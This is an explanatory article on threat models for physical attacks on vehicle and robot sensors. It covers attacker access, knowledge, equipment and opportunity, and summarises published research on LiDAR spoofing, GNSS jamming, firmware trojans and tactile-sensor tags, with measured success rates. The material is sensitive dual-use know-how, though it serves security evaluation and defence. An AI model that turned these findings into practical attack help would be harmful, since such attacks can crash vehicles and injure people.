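# Threat models for attacks on robot and vehicle sensors: attacker access, knowledge, equipment and realistic capability

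## What a threat model for sensor attacks contains

A threat model describes the goals, location, knowledge, equipment and available time of the attacker a system has to withstand. Robots, drones and automated vehicles need one for their sensors because they steer, brake and balance using sensor readings, which an outsider can sometimes alter without touching the machine or breaking into its software. Researchers have demonstrated this on nearly every common sensor, but the conditions range from a laser pointed at a sensor on a laboratory bench to a radio transmitter hidden in another car. A study states these conditions in its threat model.

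### How the sensors measure

LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic sensors send out a signal and measure what comes back, while cameras, GNSS receivers, IMUs and magnetometers only measure what reaches them. To forge an echo, an attacker has to imitate the sensor's own signal at the right moment, whereas a sensor that only receives has no signal of its own to compare against.

A LiDAR fires laser pulses and times their reflections. Light travels about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, so a pulse takes 200 nanoseconds to reach a wall 30 metres away and return. The sensor uses that delay and the direction of the beam to calculate one point in space, and a full scan is a cloud of such points. An error of 20 nanoseconds in the measured delay shifts a point by 3 metres.

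Radar sends out radio waves a few millimetres long and compares the echo with the outgoing signal to measure an object's distance and relative speed. It keeps working in weather that defeats cameras and LiDAR. Ultrasonic sensors use sound, which travels at only about 340 metres per second, so the echo from an obstacle 2 metres away takes about 12 milliseconds to return. In *SoK*, a survey of spoofing attacks on robotic vehicles, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) note that bad weather also interferes with ultrasound, which is why carmakers mostly use it for tasks like automatic parking.

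Among the receiving sensors, a camera converts light into a grid of pixel values and does not measure distance directly. A GNSS receiver calculates its position from the signals of several satellites, each of which broadcasts its location and the time it sent the message. These signals arrive with extremely low power, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a guide from the air-navigation trade body CANSO. Solar activity or a faulty transmitter can disturb them without an attacker. GPS also lacks signal authentication, according to Xu and colleagues, so a receiver has no built-in way to verify that a signal came from a satellite.

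An IMU contains gyroscopes, which sense rotation, and accelerometers, which sense acceleration. In the small chips that most robots use, movement shifts a tiny sprung mass, and the chip measures the resulting electrical change. Sound at the mass's resonant frequency can also shift it. Because a gyroscope measures the rate of rotation, a steady offset of 1 degree per second adds up to a heading error of 10 degrees after 10 seconds.

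The magnetometer, a compass that some makers package with the IMU, is easily disturbed. HippoCampus Robotics' *Available Sensors*, the documentation of an underwater-robotics project, describes a vehicle whose compass readings are unusable inside a steel tank. The accelerometer still gives pitch and roll there, from the direction of gravity, but heading has to come from another source.

Optical-flow sensors let a drone hold its position where there is no GNSS. A downward-facing camera measures how fast the ground's texture moves past, and a separate distance sensor measures the height, which is needed to convert that apparent motion into speed. An apparent motion of 0.5 radians per second means 1 metre per second at a height of 2 metres, but 2 metres per second at 4 metres. PX4's *Optical Flow*, documentation for a widely used open-source drone autopilot, recommends a LiDAR for the distance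 measurement, so an optical-flow unit usually combines a camera, which only receives light, with a distance sensor that emits a signal.

### From one reading to one action

When a laser pulse from an automated car's LiDAR hits a van 40 metres ahead, it reflects off the van's rear doors and reaches a photodiode about 267 nanoseconds after it left the LiDAR. The photodiode is the transducer, the part that turns a physical stimulus into an electrical signal. Amplifiers and filters strengthen and clean that signal, a converter digitises it, and a communication interface passes it to the car's computer. In *SoK*, a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) find the same sequence of components in most modern sensors and treat every component, including the power supply, as a possible point of attack.

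The computer now has one point among many. In the perception stage, an object detector, usually a neural network, groups nearby points into a box labelled "vehicle". Fusion software compares the box with camera and radar data for the same place. A tracker links it to boxes from earlier scans to estimate the van's speed, and a prediction module extrapolates the van's position a few seconds ahead. Planning software then picks a manoeuvre, such as slowing down, and the controller converts it into brake pressure. The car slows, the next scan captures a slightly different scene, and the cycle repeats. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, structures its whole review around this loop between action and observation.

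A vehicle estimates its own position and motion by combining several sensors. According to PX4's *Sensor Hardware & Setup*, a drone running that autopilot needs at least a gyroscope, an accelerometer, a magnetometer and a barometer, plus GPS or another positioning system for all its automatic modes to work. An estimator, commonly a Kalman filter, predicts the drone's state from the gyroscope and accelerometer, compares the prediction with the other sensors' measurements, and corrects it by a weighted share of the difference. It first checks the size of that difference. The filter described in *EKF2 Estimation System*, from the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, gives each difference a score. It uses measurements that score below 1 and rejects those above 1, and good sensors typically stay under 0.3 in flight. A spoofer who makes the reported position jump may therefore achieve nothing. Zhang,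 Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey that traces sensor errors through cars, ground robots and drones, observe that GPS spoofing often begins with small errors that then grow.

Some false readings go through far fewer checks than the van's echo does. PX4's low-level controllers stabilise the drone directly from IMU data, and Zhang and colleagues report that they run at 400 cycles per second. A false rotation reading can therefore affect the motors within milliseconds, without passing through a planner. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which false IMU data brought a drone down.

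Both surveys cover systems built from separate software modules and leave out designs in which one learned model turns sensor data into driving commands. Such designs are becoming more common in robotics, and their threat models need a new list of the stages at which an error might stop propagating.

### Kinds of attack

Spoofing makes a sensor report something false that looks valid, while jamming overwhelms the sensor so that it reports nothing useful. For satellite navigation, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, similarly describes jamming as deliberate radio interference that stops receivers locking onto satellites, and spoofing as the broadcast of counterfeit satellite signals that lead to wrong position or time. In a spoofing example from Xu and colleagues, a drone receives false coordinates that place it inside a no-fly zone, and its own rules force it to land.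 Jamming can be simpler. In a definition reproduced in a briefing by ICAO (2026), the United Nations' civil aviation agency, a ground transmitter emits noise on GPS frequencies and receivers lose the satellites.

A threat model for sensor attacks should include jamming, because a vehicle loses the use of a jammed sensor even if it detects the attack. Xu and colleagues leave jamming out of their survey because it is crude and easy to detect, which is reasonable for a study of deception. Jamming is also common. For the week to 25 November 2026, EASA listed 43 regions of airspace with signs of GNSS interference and marked only six of them for spoofing.

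The terms "spoofing" and "jamming" describe an attack's effect, not how the attacker produces it. An emitter attack sends a signal at the sensor. For example, a laser unit can fire timed pulses into a LiDAR to make a non-existent obstacle appear in the scan. A placed-object attack leaves something for the sensor to pick up, such as a sticker on a stop sign that makes a camera-based classifier label the sign as a speed-limit sign. An attacker can also combine the two. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which a printed patch makes detection fail only when sound disturbs the camera's stabiliser.

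Papers disagree about how to classify the sticker. The camera records the altered sign quite accurately, and the neural network then makes the mistake. Xu and colleagues still count stickers as camera spoofing, while Xiao and colleagues exclude them because they exploit no weakness in the sensor. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats "adversarial attacks" as digital and "sensor spoofing" as physical, which would make a printed sticker spoofing even though it affects only the model. A threat model avoids this dispute by naming the object, the sensor and the component that errs.

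### The five parts

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning models, argues that a defence without a threat model is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Suppose a developer claims only that a car is "robust to LiDAR spoofing". A critic can refute this by imagining an attacker who unbolts the sensor, and the developer can dismiss any real failure as unrealistic, so neither learns anything about the car.

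Under their guide, a threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Research on image classifiers often defines capability by a single number, ε. The attacker may replace an image x with an altered image x′ provided that D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures how different the two are. Robustness is then the average, over many images, of the worst loss that any permitted x′ can cause. Distance, power, weight and time, rather than ε, limit a physical attacker, so the permitted set becomes every sensor reading that the attacker can produce from a given position, with given equipment, in the time available. Nobody can write that set down exactly, so the practical approach is to divide capabilities into access, equipment and opportunity and describe each. Together with goal and knowledge, these make five parts.

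A threat model must include the attacker's goal at a specific level of the system, such as the sensor's data or the vehicle's behavior. Making false points appear in the scan and making the car brake hard are different goals, and an experiment can achieve one without the other. It also helps to specify whether the attacker wants a single abrupt event or a slow diversion, such as guiding a vehicle to the wrong destination by shifting its GPS position in small steps.

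Access is where the attacker or their device is relative to the sensor, and what they can touch or observe. Xu and colleagues call it standard to assume that the attacker cannot alter the vehicle's settings or install software on it, and can only change the surroundings or interfere with the sensor's input. Xiao and colleagues note that attackers often have to judge whether an attack has worked from indirect signs, such as an indicator light or a change in the machine's behaviour.

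The usual terms for an attacker's knowledge come from machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US standards institute NIST, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, for example someone who knows the architecture but not the trained parameters. An attacker may know some parts of a robot and not others, and "white-box" in a radar paper can mean only that the attacker knows the radar's waveform, so the label is useful only when it comes with the name of the part it refers to.

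A threat model describes the attacker's equipment by its size, weight, power and cost (SWaP-C), an abbreviation engineers mostly use for what a vehicle has to carry. The surveys cover these properties only in part. Xu and colleagues sort devices into three price bands and by whether they are larger or smaller than a mug. Xiao and colleagues use five price bands and three sizes (hand-held, backpack and fixed installation). Neither scale includes weight or electrical power, which may well determine whether a drone could carry the device or a battery could run it.

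Opportunity covers how long the sensor stays within the attacker's reach, how many tries the attacker gets, and the light and weather conditions during the attack. Sustaining an attack often matters more than succeeding once. Tracking software tolerates an occasional missed detection, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so an attacker who wants an object to vanish has to suppress it in scan after scan.

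### One claim, two threat models

The claim "the LiDAR can be fooled" could rest on either of two hypothetical experiments. In the first, the sensor sits on a bench. In the second, it is on the roof of a car that passes a roadside attacker at 50 kilometres per hour, or 13.9 metres per second. The attacker has a clear line to the sensor while the car travels from 60 metres away to 10 metres away, which takes 3.6 seconds, or 36 scans at ten scans per second.

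| Part | Sensor on a bench | Passing car |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any false points in the scan | Hard braking |
| Access | 2 metres away, scan visible on a screen | Roadside, no view of the scan |
| Knowledge | Exact sensor model, studied for weeks | Sensor guessed from its housing, driving software unknown |
| Equipment | Fills a table, runs on mains power | Fits in a bag, runs on a battery |
| Opportunity | A whole afternoon, any number of tries | 3.6 seconds, one try |

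A claim about what an attacker can do may hold in laboratory tests but not on the road. Zhang and colleagues describe this gap for LiDAR. Experiments on certain hardware have shown that a laser can create a fake vehicle ahead, but attackers can inject only a limited number of points within a narrow range of angles, and newer LiDARs vary their pulse timing or mark their pulses. It remains difficult to fake an object within 5 metres of a modern sensor, where a fake obstacle would most directly trigger hard braking.

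A failure on the bench would be more informative than a success. If the method does not work with every advantage in the left-hand column, a roadside attacker is unlikely to succeed with it. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue about attacker knowledge that a defence that survives a white-box attacker also survives a black-box one, but the converse does not necessarily hold.

### The order of work

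Once the goal is fixed, the author of a threat model takes these steps:

1. Place the attacker and their device, and say what they can touch and observe.
2. State what they know about each relevant part of the target.
3. Work out whether their signal or object can affect the sensor at that range, with that aim and power.
4. Add up the size, weight and cost of everything they need.
5. Check how many real vehicles meet the conditions on which the attack depends.
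6. Follow the sensor error through the software to the vehicle's behaviour.
7. Rate how feasible the whole attack is.
8. Decide how strong an attacker to test against.
9. Write the statement, and have someone else review it.

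## Where the attacker stands and what they can touch

The attacker and their device are often in different places, so a threat model has to record the access each one has. Someone who sticks a label on a parcel may be in another city by the time a robot picks up the parcel.

The table lists five common attacker positions, ordered only by their access to the target, from least to most. An attack from the roadside can take more equipment and skill than one that involves touching the car.

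| Position | What the attacker can observe | Time available | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object left in the scene | Nothing, unless they stay to watch | Until someone removes the object | While placing it; the object stays behind as evidence |
| Device at the roadside | The vehicle's approach and its reaction | Seconds per pass | Throughout the attack |
| Device in a vehicle alongside | The target's behaviour, continuously | Minutes | Throughout, though the device can stay out of sight |
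| Device attached to the target | Whatever the device records or sends back | Until the battery dies or someone finds it | While attaching it; the device stays behind as evidence |
| Tampering in the supply chain | The sensor's design or circuitry beforehand, and perhaps its data later | Up to the sensor's working life | During the tampering, and again if the attack needs a trigger |

### An object in the scene

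Some robot hands sense force with a magnet set in a soft layer. Chips underneath measure how the magnetic field changes as the layer deforms. In *PhantomTac*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) fooled such a sensor with a thin magnetic tag hidden under an ordinary sticker. The attacker needs brief access to the object or its packaging, for example in a parcel-sorting centre, and can then leave. In one test, a robot arm closed its gripper on a small box until the force reading reached a threshold, which normally happened 6.5 seconds into the task. A tag that raised the reading brought this forward to 4.5 seconds, so the arm set off without a firm grip and dropped the box.

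The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time when the gripper landed within 8 millimetres of the expected spot, but nobody is there to correct a larger miss. The tag also has to be almost in contact with the sensor, because a magnet's field falls with the cube of distance. This position therefore suits an attacker who can predict what the robot will grip and where.

A sticker on a road sign works at a greater distance but has a similar limitation. Every passing vehicle encounters it for as long as it stays up, but the attacker cannot adapt it to a particular car or moment. An unpowered object also cannot broadcast false satellite signals or vibrate a gyroscope, so those attacks need an emitter.

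Exposure covers both the risk that someone catches the attacker and the risk that someone notices the attack, and one can be high while the other is low. Xu and colleagues classify stickers as passive, since the attacker need not be present, but rate them as something the victim could notice. They classify GPS spoofing as active, since the attacker has to transmit, but rate the victim as unlikely to notice it.

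### Beside the road and alongside

An attacker with a roadside emitter has to wait for the target, and the time available is the length of usable road divided by the relative speed. The passing car in the earlier example covered 50 metres in 3.6 seconds. An attacker driving in the same direction as the target, at a speed that differs by 2 kilometres per hour, would have 90 seconds before their relative position changed by 50 metres.

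The longer window matters for attacks that build up gradually, such as moving a GPS position off course in small steps. Xu and colleagues cite a GPS spoofer that can work from inside another vehicle 40 metres away. A roadside device better suits an attack that needs only a short, abrupt effect, but it still has to work consistently because a 3.6-second window leaves little time to make up for misses. Zhang and colleagues grade attacks by this continuity, from those that affect a single frame of sensor data to those that cause an error in every frame.

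Some attacks have too short a range to work from either position. According to Xiao and colleagues, the longest demonstrated range for disturbing motion sensors and similar devices with sound is 7.7 metres, or roughly two traffic lanes. Most attacks using radiated electromagnetic interference have worked only within about 10 centimetres. Lasers have reached microphones 25 metres away, but at long range they usually need a fixed mount such as a tripod, which is hard to use with a moving car. Xiao and colleagues also warn that researchers tend to choose threat models that favour their attacks, which may make those attacks look more practical than they are.

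Having to aim at the sensor also makes an attack harder. In *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues (2018) doubted that anyone could spoof the LiDAR of a car moving fast or in dense traffic. Researchers have since tested roadside LiDAR spoofing against cars at speed.

### On the target itself

A device attached to the vehicle travels with it, so the attacker does not have to track a moving sensor, and a range of 10 centimetres may be enough. A real attack on a wheel-speed sensor would probably require a device fixed near the wheel, because the sensor detects magnetism across a small gap. In a simulation in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016), a false low reading from one rear wheel made a braking car skid off an icy road.

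Interference can also travel along a power cable. Xiao and colleagues report attacks of this type at more than 10 metres. An attacker at the other end of the supply may be able to reach a mains-powered robot arm this way, but not a drone in flight.

An attacker with more access can tamper with the wiring. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model for robots controlled by language models, describes how hardware inserted between a camera and its computer can alter each image before it reaches any software check. Other attacks need no added device. Monteuuis and colleagues consider it physically easy for an attacker to change a sensor's position, angle or settings, and say this attack is rarely discussed. They also describe a mechanic who swaps a camera for one with a faulty detection algorithm. A mechanic may have the car for hours and a legitimate reason to open it, so they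 are much less likely to be caught than a stranger doing the same thing in a car park.

An attacker can still be caught after the attack if investigators can trace it. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* finds that the main components of the robots it models keep no cryptographically signed logs, so after an accident nobody could reliably tell whether a false sensor input, an operator's instruction or the language model's plan had caused it. A threat model for such a robot should not assume that fear of discovery will deter the attacker.

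### The non-invasive assumption

Most papers on sensor attacks exclude tampering with the sensor. Shoukry and colleagues state this assumption unusually clearly. Their attacker has no access to the sensor's hardware, firmware or software, either directly or through a network, and can only manipulate the physical signal on its way to the sensor. They give several reasons:

- Engineers often install sensors inside the body of a vehicle or machine.
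- Tamper-proof packaging can protect the ones that people can reach.
- Cars can detect a disconnected sensor and warn the driver.
- Many sensors do a single job and accept no remote updates or commands.

The assumption also makes experiments more informative. An attacker who can rewrite a sensor's firmware can produce almost any reading, so testing a defence against forged light or sound would reveal little about that attacker.

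A device taped near a wheel touches the car but not the sensor. Shoukry and colleagues' definition allows such a device, but Xu and colleagues assume an attacker with no direct access to the vehicle. A threat model should therefore specify separately whether the attacker may touch the vehicle, the sensor's housing, its cables and its firmware.

Shoukry and colleagues also assume that the object being measured is trustworthy, because altering it would usually be impractical or conspicuous. This assumption excludes attacks that use altered road signs or tagged parcels. The hidden tag in *PhantomTac* shows that an altered object can be quite inconspicuous, at least for one type of touch sensor.

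The reasons for excluding firmware attacks fit a wheel-speed sensor better than a modern LiDAR. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, point out that a LiDAR contains processors and proprietary firmware, receives updates after sale, and often has calibration settings that a technician can change in the field. Manufacturers can sign firmware so that a device rejects unauthorised versions, but this does not help if someone inserts malicious code before it is signed, and the signature may not cover the calibration data. For a LiDAR, assuming a non-invasive attacker limits what a study tests and is weak evidence that tampering cannot happen.

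### Inside the sensor

An attacker who has compromised one sensor still has only partial information. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) models malicious code that can read and alter the data packets of a single camera or LiDAR. The code has the packet format and the sensor's datasheet, but no information about which other sensors the car has, how high its own sensor is mounted, or what the driving software outputs.

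The code can work out some of this. If a LiDAR beam points down at an angle φ and hits level ground at a distance ρ, the sensor's height is h = ρ sin φ. For example, a return from 10 metres away at 10 degrees below horizontal means the sensor is 1.74 metres above the road. The code can also look for other vehicles in the data. Its lightweight detector found only 57% of real objects in noisy sequences, but the code picked a genuine target about 95% of the time by following candidates over several scans.

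It must do all this in real time without breaking the packet format. It can change the distance in a LiDAR return but has almost no control over the direction. Too many missing points or irregular timestamps would trigger basic integrity checks.

These limits did not prevent serious effects. In a simulator running Baidu's Apollo driving software with both camera and LiDAR, a fake object caused emergency braking, and replaying earlier LiDAR data in reverse led to a collision with a stopped car. Neither attack needed knowledge of the scene. Attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety because the fusion software relied mainly on LiDAR for 3D positions. That result would not apply to a vehicle without LiDAR. Hallyburton and colleagues tested the attacks on recorded driving data and in simulation, not on physical vehicles.

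In their 2026 study, Hallyburton and Pajic moved to real hardware, placing dormant malware in a LiDAR's firmware and activating it with a hand-held light source. The light only triggered the malware, which then added or removed points itself. Activation worked from 300 feet (91 metres) with a stationary sensor and in drive-by tests at up to 35 miles per hour (56 kilometres per hour). Indoors, it worked at about 150 feet (46 metres), including by reflection off walls and ceilings.

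They then tested a military-style autonomous vehicle running its normal production software, triggering the malware from roughly 100 feet (30 metres) away. Cutting off the LiDAR data caused an emergency stop. Fake obstacles made the vehicle swerve and abandon its mission. When the malware removed a real obstacle from the data, the vehicle drove into that obstacle, even though its cameras were working normally.

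An attacker can also tamper with a sensor's circuitry. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) modified 14 sensors so that an outside signal, such as ultrasound or light, would activate a hidden fault. The triggers worked more than 95% of the time on average. Ultrasound could silence one modified microphone from 5.1 metres away, compared with 0.5 metres for an unmodified one at the same power. Some faults persisted after the signal stopped, so the attacker did not have to keep transmitting.

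### The cost of getting inside

Hallyburton and Pajic claim that their attacker needs neither precise aiming nor a sustained presence at the time of the attack. Their experiments support this, since a brief signal, even a reflected one, was enough to trigger the malware, which carried out the rest of the attack. But the trigger failed through a commercial building's window, and outdoor light occasionally set off the malware by accident.

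The experiments did not test how hard it is to implant the malware. Engineers from Ouster, the LiDAR's manufacturer, helped modify the firmware in a closed test environment. The study names compromised suppliers, updates and maintenance interfaces as possible ways in, but the researchers did not have to get in through any of them. They state that the work does not indicate a vulnerability in Ouster's commercial products or supply chain.

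Wang and colleagues describe what an attacker would face at each stage. A malicious designer knows the circuit but has to get the change past design review and calibration. An attacker at the chip factory has to make the altered circuit work despite normal manufacturing variation, and a comparison with a trusted design could reveal the change. Someone in assembly or repair can reach the circuit board directly but has limited space and has to get past the enclosure. By then, however, the sensor has usually passed its factory inspection, and routine service tests are unlikely to find a dormant change.

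Hallyburton and Pajic also argue that an attacker does the work of implantation only once, while other attacks take work every time. If implantation takes C days, a roadside attack takes s days per target, and triggering an implant takes t days per target, the implant saves work only when there are more than C / (s − t) targets. With invented figures of 450 days, 5 days and half a day, that is more than 100 targets. This favours an attacker who wants to disrupt a fleet. Someone targeting one particular car would also have to make sure that the tampered sensor ended up on it, which is easier for a mechanic than for someone at a chip factory.

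The calculation assumes that the roadside attack works. If the sensor resists it, an implant may be the only option, whatever the price. The calculation also ignores the risk of discovery. If each of 1,000 compromised sensors misfired once a year, the fleet would have almost three unexplained faults a day, and its operator would probably investigate.

The LiDAR study is good evidence of what an attacker could do with a compromised sensor. Estimating how likely they are to compromise one requires separate evidence, such as an audit of the supplier, the update process and access to the vehicle during maintenance.

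### Feedback and further tries

Unlimited tries on a bench can make an unreliable attack look strong. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten tries, but a roadside attacker may get only one. Tries are also rarely independent. If a sensor's design blocks the attack, all ten tries will fail unless the attacker can see what went wrong and change something.

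Outside the laboratory, the attacker usually has only indirect evidence of whether an attack worked. From the roadside or another car, they may see the target brake or swerve, but they cannot easily tell whether the attack was the cause. An attack that made the vehicle detect a false object without changing its motion would look like a failure.

Hallyburton and Pajic assume that the attacker sends the trigger without seeing the LiDAR data or the state of the malware. The attacker in *What Would Trojans Do?* has the sensor's raw data but not the driving software's output. Malicious code with that access could perhaps infer from later scans that the car had slowed down.

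An attacker can replace some of this feedback by rehearsing on a sensor of the same model as the target's. *PhantomTac* took 882 force readings from such a sensor before designing its tags, and a real attacker could buy one and do the same. Rehearsal does not help if the robot grips the object in an unexpected place.

A threat model should state what the attacker sees after each attempt, how soon they can try again, and what a failed attempt leaves behind. A failed laser pulse may leave no trace, but if an attempt makes the robot stop with a fault, the robot may be in a workshop, out of reach, before the attacker can try again.

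## What the attacker knows

Xiao and colleagues classify disturbing a gyroscope with sound as a white-box attack because the attacker has to know the chip's resonant frequency. They classify blinding a camera with a laser as black-box because any optical sensor saturates in strong enough light. They point out that both ratings cover only the attacker's knowledge of the sensor, not of the system that uses its readings.

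Papers use "white-box" to describe knowledge of different parts of a system. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) assumes white-box access to the neural network that detects obstacles and to the software around it. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) classifies an attack as white-box if it depends on the exact order and timing of a LiDAR's laser pulses.

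Researchers have labelled the same attack both black-box and white-box. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to make a car detect a fake vehicle, and calls it the first black-box attack of its kind because it uses no information about the detection model. Sato and colleagues list it as white-box because the attacker has to synchronise with the LiDAR. Both labels are correct, one for the detection model and the other for the sensor. But someone who reads only "black-box" might expect the attack to work on any car with a LiDAR, and Sun and colleagues had measured their spoofer's abilities on a single older LiDAR, the Velodyne VLP-16.

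### Four layers

A threat model can avoid this confusion by rating the attacker's knowledge separately for four layers. In the table, "weights" are the numbers a neural network learns during training.

| Layer | Full knowledge | Partial knowledge | No knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor hardware | Exact model and its measured behaviour, such as resonant frequency or laser firing pattern | Sensor model and datasheet | Type of sensor only |
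| Perception model | Architecture, weights, and the processing before and after the network | Architecture without the weights, or a similar model | Its task only, such as detecting vehicles |
| Vehicle software and settings | Fusion, tracking, planning and control code, with the target's own settings | Public code that the vehicle may use, with default settings | Outward behaviour only |
| State at run time | Live sensor data, or the exact moment of each measurement | Rough timing, position and speed, observed from outside | Nothing about the current moment |

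Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the sensor hardware and exactly when it fires each laser pulse, but nothing about the perception model or the vehicle's software.

The last layer has its own row because an attacker can know a design completely and still not know the values it is using at that moment. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a LiDAR chip built to resist spoofing. In its threat model, the attacker can fire laser pulses at any time and intensity and may know how the defence works, but cannot predict the random values that the LiDAR picks for each shot.

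*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) also describes the attacker's knowledge part by part. The target is SLAM, software that locates a vehicle by matching successive LiDAR scans. The attacker knows the vehicle's route and the LiDAR's specifications, but has no access to the internal software or the onboard data. But the attack's design depends on a software setting, the maximum distance between two points that the SLAM software will match. An attacker would have to guess this setting or take it from public code, so "partial" would describe their knowledge of the software better than "none".

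### Where the knowledge comes from

Datasheets are the easiest source of information about a sensor, but they leave out much of what a spoofer needs. Sato and colleagues had to measure the intervals between laser pulses because the datasheets did not give them. Xiao and colleagues note that datasheets usually omit a sensor's response to signals it was not designed to detect, such as a microphone's response to laser light.

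An attacker can fill these gaps by buying an identical unit and testing it. For attacks with electromagnetic interference, this usually means trying a range of frequencies to find the ones the sensor responds to. The unit has to match the target closely. According to Xiao and colleagues, packaging and assembly can introduce new resonances, so a motion sensor may behave differently on a test board than inside a drone. Testing on a whole drone would be more reliable, but also more expensive.

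Some hardware is not for sale. Sato and colleagues could not test the LiDARs on Waymo's robotaxis because the company's own designs were not on the market. An outside attacker would face the same obstacle, although an insider or a thief might not.

Attackers can learn about the perception model from open-source code. Cao and colleagues attacked Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and argued that attackers could obtain similar access to other systems by reverse engineering. Sun and colleagues doubted this because very few companies release their perception software. Public code also goes out of date. Cao and colleagues attacked Apollo 2.5, then the latest version, and a year later Sun and colleagues tested version 5.0.

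Access to the model made a large difference in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Without it, none of the patterns of false points they tried, including a fake wall, produced an obstacle in Apollo's output. Their spoofer could cover only about 8 degrees of the LiDAR's horizontal view, too narrow to imitate a complete car at close range. They then used the model's internals to search for patterns that the model would mistake for a vehicle. A standard optimisation method succeeded 30% of the time on average, and starting the search from many different positions raised this to about 75%.

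Whether these patterns worked depended heavily on the model. Sun and colleagues used the same method to make 20 patterns that fooled Apollo 5.0, but none of them fooled two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN. With only 20 patterns, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, but an attacker could hardly rely on a pattern made for one detector to fool another.

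Sun and colleagues then found an attack that needed no access to any of the models. It exploited a weakness that all three detectors shared, which was more useful than having the weights of one of them. When one car partly hides another, the LiDAR receives few points from the hidden car, and detectors learn to recognise a vehicle from those few points. All three also reported a vehicle from so few points directly in front of the LiDAR, where nothing could be hiding the rest of it. The attack used 60 false points, whereas a real car at that distance would produce roughly 2,000, and it succeeded about 80% of the time on recorded driving scenes.

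An attacker can learn other things only during the attack. A person at the roadside can see where a vehicle is and roughly how fast it is moving. They can also detect a LiDAR's beam with a light sensor, but it is much harder to tell when a camera takes each picture.

### Why trial and error rarely works

Black-box attacks in machine learning often refine an input over thousands of queries to an online service. An attacker targeting a vehicle doesn't have time for that many queries and can't see the model's outputs.

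Suppose an attack takes 10,000 queries. The roadside attacker in the earlier example had a clear view of a passing car for 36 scans. Even if every scan counted as one query, the attacker would need 278 passes. An attacker who drove alongside for 90 seconds would get 900 scans, less than a tenth of the number needed. A fleet of identical vehicles would provide more passes, but the attacker would learn little more from each one than whether the car braked.

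The attacker therefore has to make the queries beforehand, on a copy of the target's model or a substitute. An attack developed this way and then used on a model the attacker cannot inspect is a transfer attack, and its success depends on how similar the two models are. A paper that allows unlimited queries during the attack should explain how the attacker sends them and sees the results.

### Drawing a shape in a LiDAR scan

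To inject a chosen shape, such as the back of a car, an attacker has to place each false point at a particular direction and distance, which requires knowing when the LiDAR fires each pulse. The attacker therefore has to know the LiDAR's firing pattern in advance and detect where the LiDAR is in that pattern during the attack.

Sato and colleagues first tested how well an attacker could do this on the VLP-16, the model used in most earlier experiments. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points, compared with about 200 for Sun and colleagues. Individual points were off by about 10 centimetres within a scan, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans.

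With that many points, an attacker can draw a complete car and no longer needs to know the detector's weaknesses. Sun and colleagues proposed a software defence that rejects vehicles whose sparse points make no physical sense. It reduced the success rate of their own attack to 5.5%, but it may fail against a spoofer that can produce a full set of points, which would leave few physical inconsistencies to detect.

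Sato and colleagues studied nine LiDAR models and measured injection on seven. Only the VLP-16 let the attacker inject chosen shapes. Another older Velodyne, the VLP-32c, fires two pulses at once. The attacker's beam reaches the receivers for both, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. Cao and colleagues had expected their VLP-16 results to carry over to a more advanced Velodyne because the two shared a design principle. The VLP-32c results suggest that such expectations need to be tested, even between products of the same company.

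### Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting

All five newer models in the injection tests had one of two features that prevent synchronisation. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that manufacturers originally added both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, and that protection against attackers was a side effect.

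Timing randomisation varies when the LiDAR fires each pulse. The attacker can still send a pulse into the LiDAR, but can no longer control how far away the false point appears. In Sato and colleagues' measurements, the standard deviation of that distance ranged from 1.5 metres on one LiDAR to 110 metres on another.

Pulse fingerprinting marks the pulses so that the LiDAR can recognise its own echoes. The Hesai XT32 sends two pulses for each distance measurement. Sato and colleagues concluded that it probably checks the interval between them and rejects pulses with the wrong spacing, although they found no official documentation confirming this.

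The table gives their results for random injection on the newer models and synchronised injection on the two older ones. The last column gives the share of real points removed by a cruder attack that needs no timing, counting only points within the angle it reached.

| LiDAR | Relevant feature | False points injected | Chosen shape possible | Points removed without timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 (older) | None | 6,523 | Yes | 78.1% |
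| VLP-32c (older) | Two pulses at once | 9,711 | No | 72.2% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 | No | 43.8% |
| RoboSense Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | No | 24.8% |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | No | 79.9% |
| Intel L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 | No | 91.3% |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | No | 2.1% |

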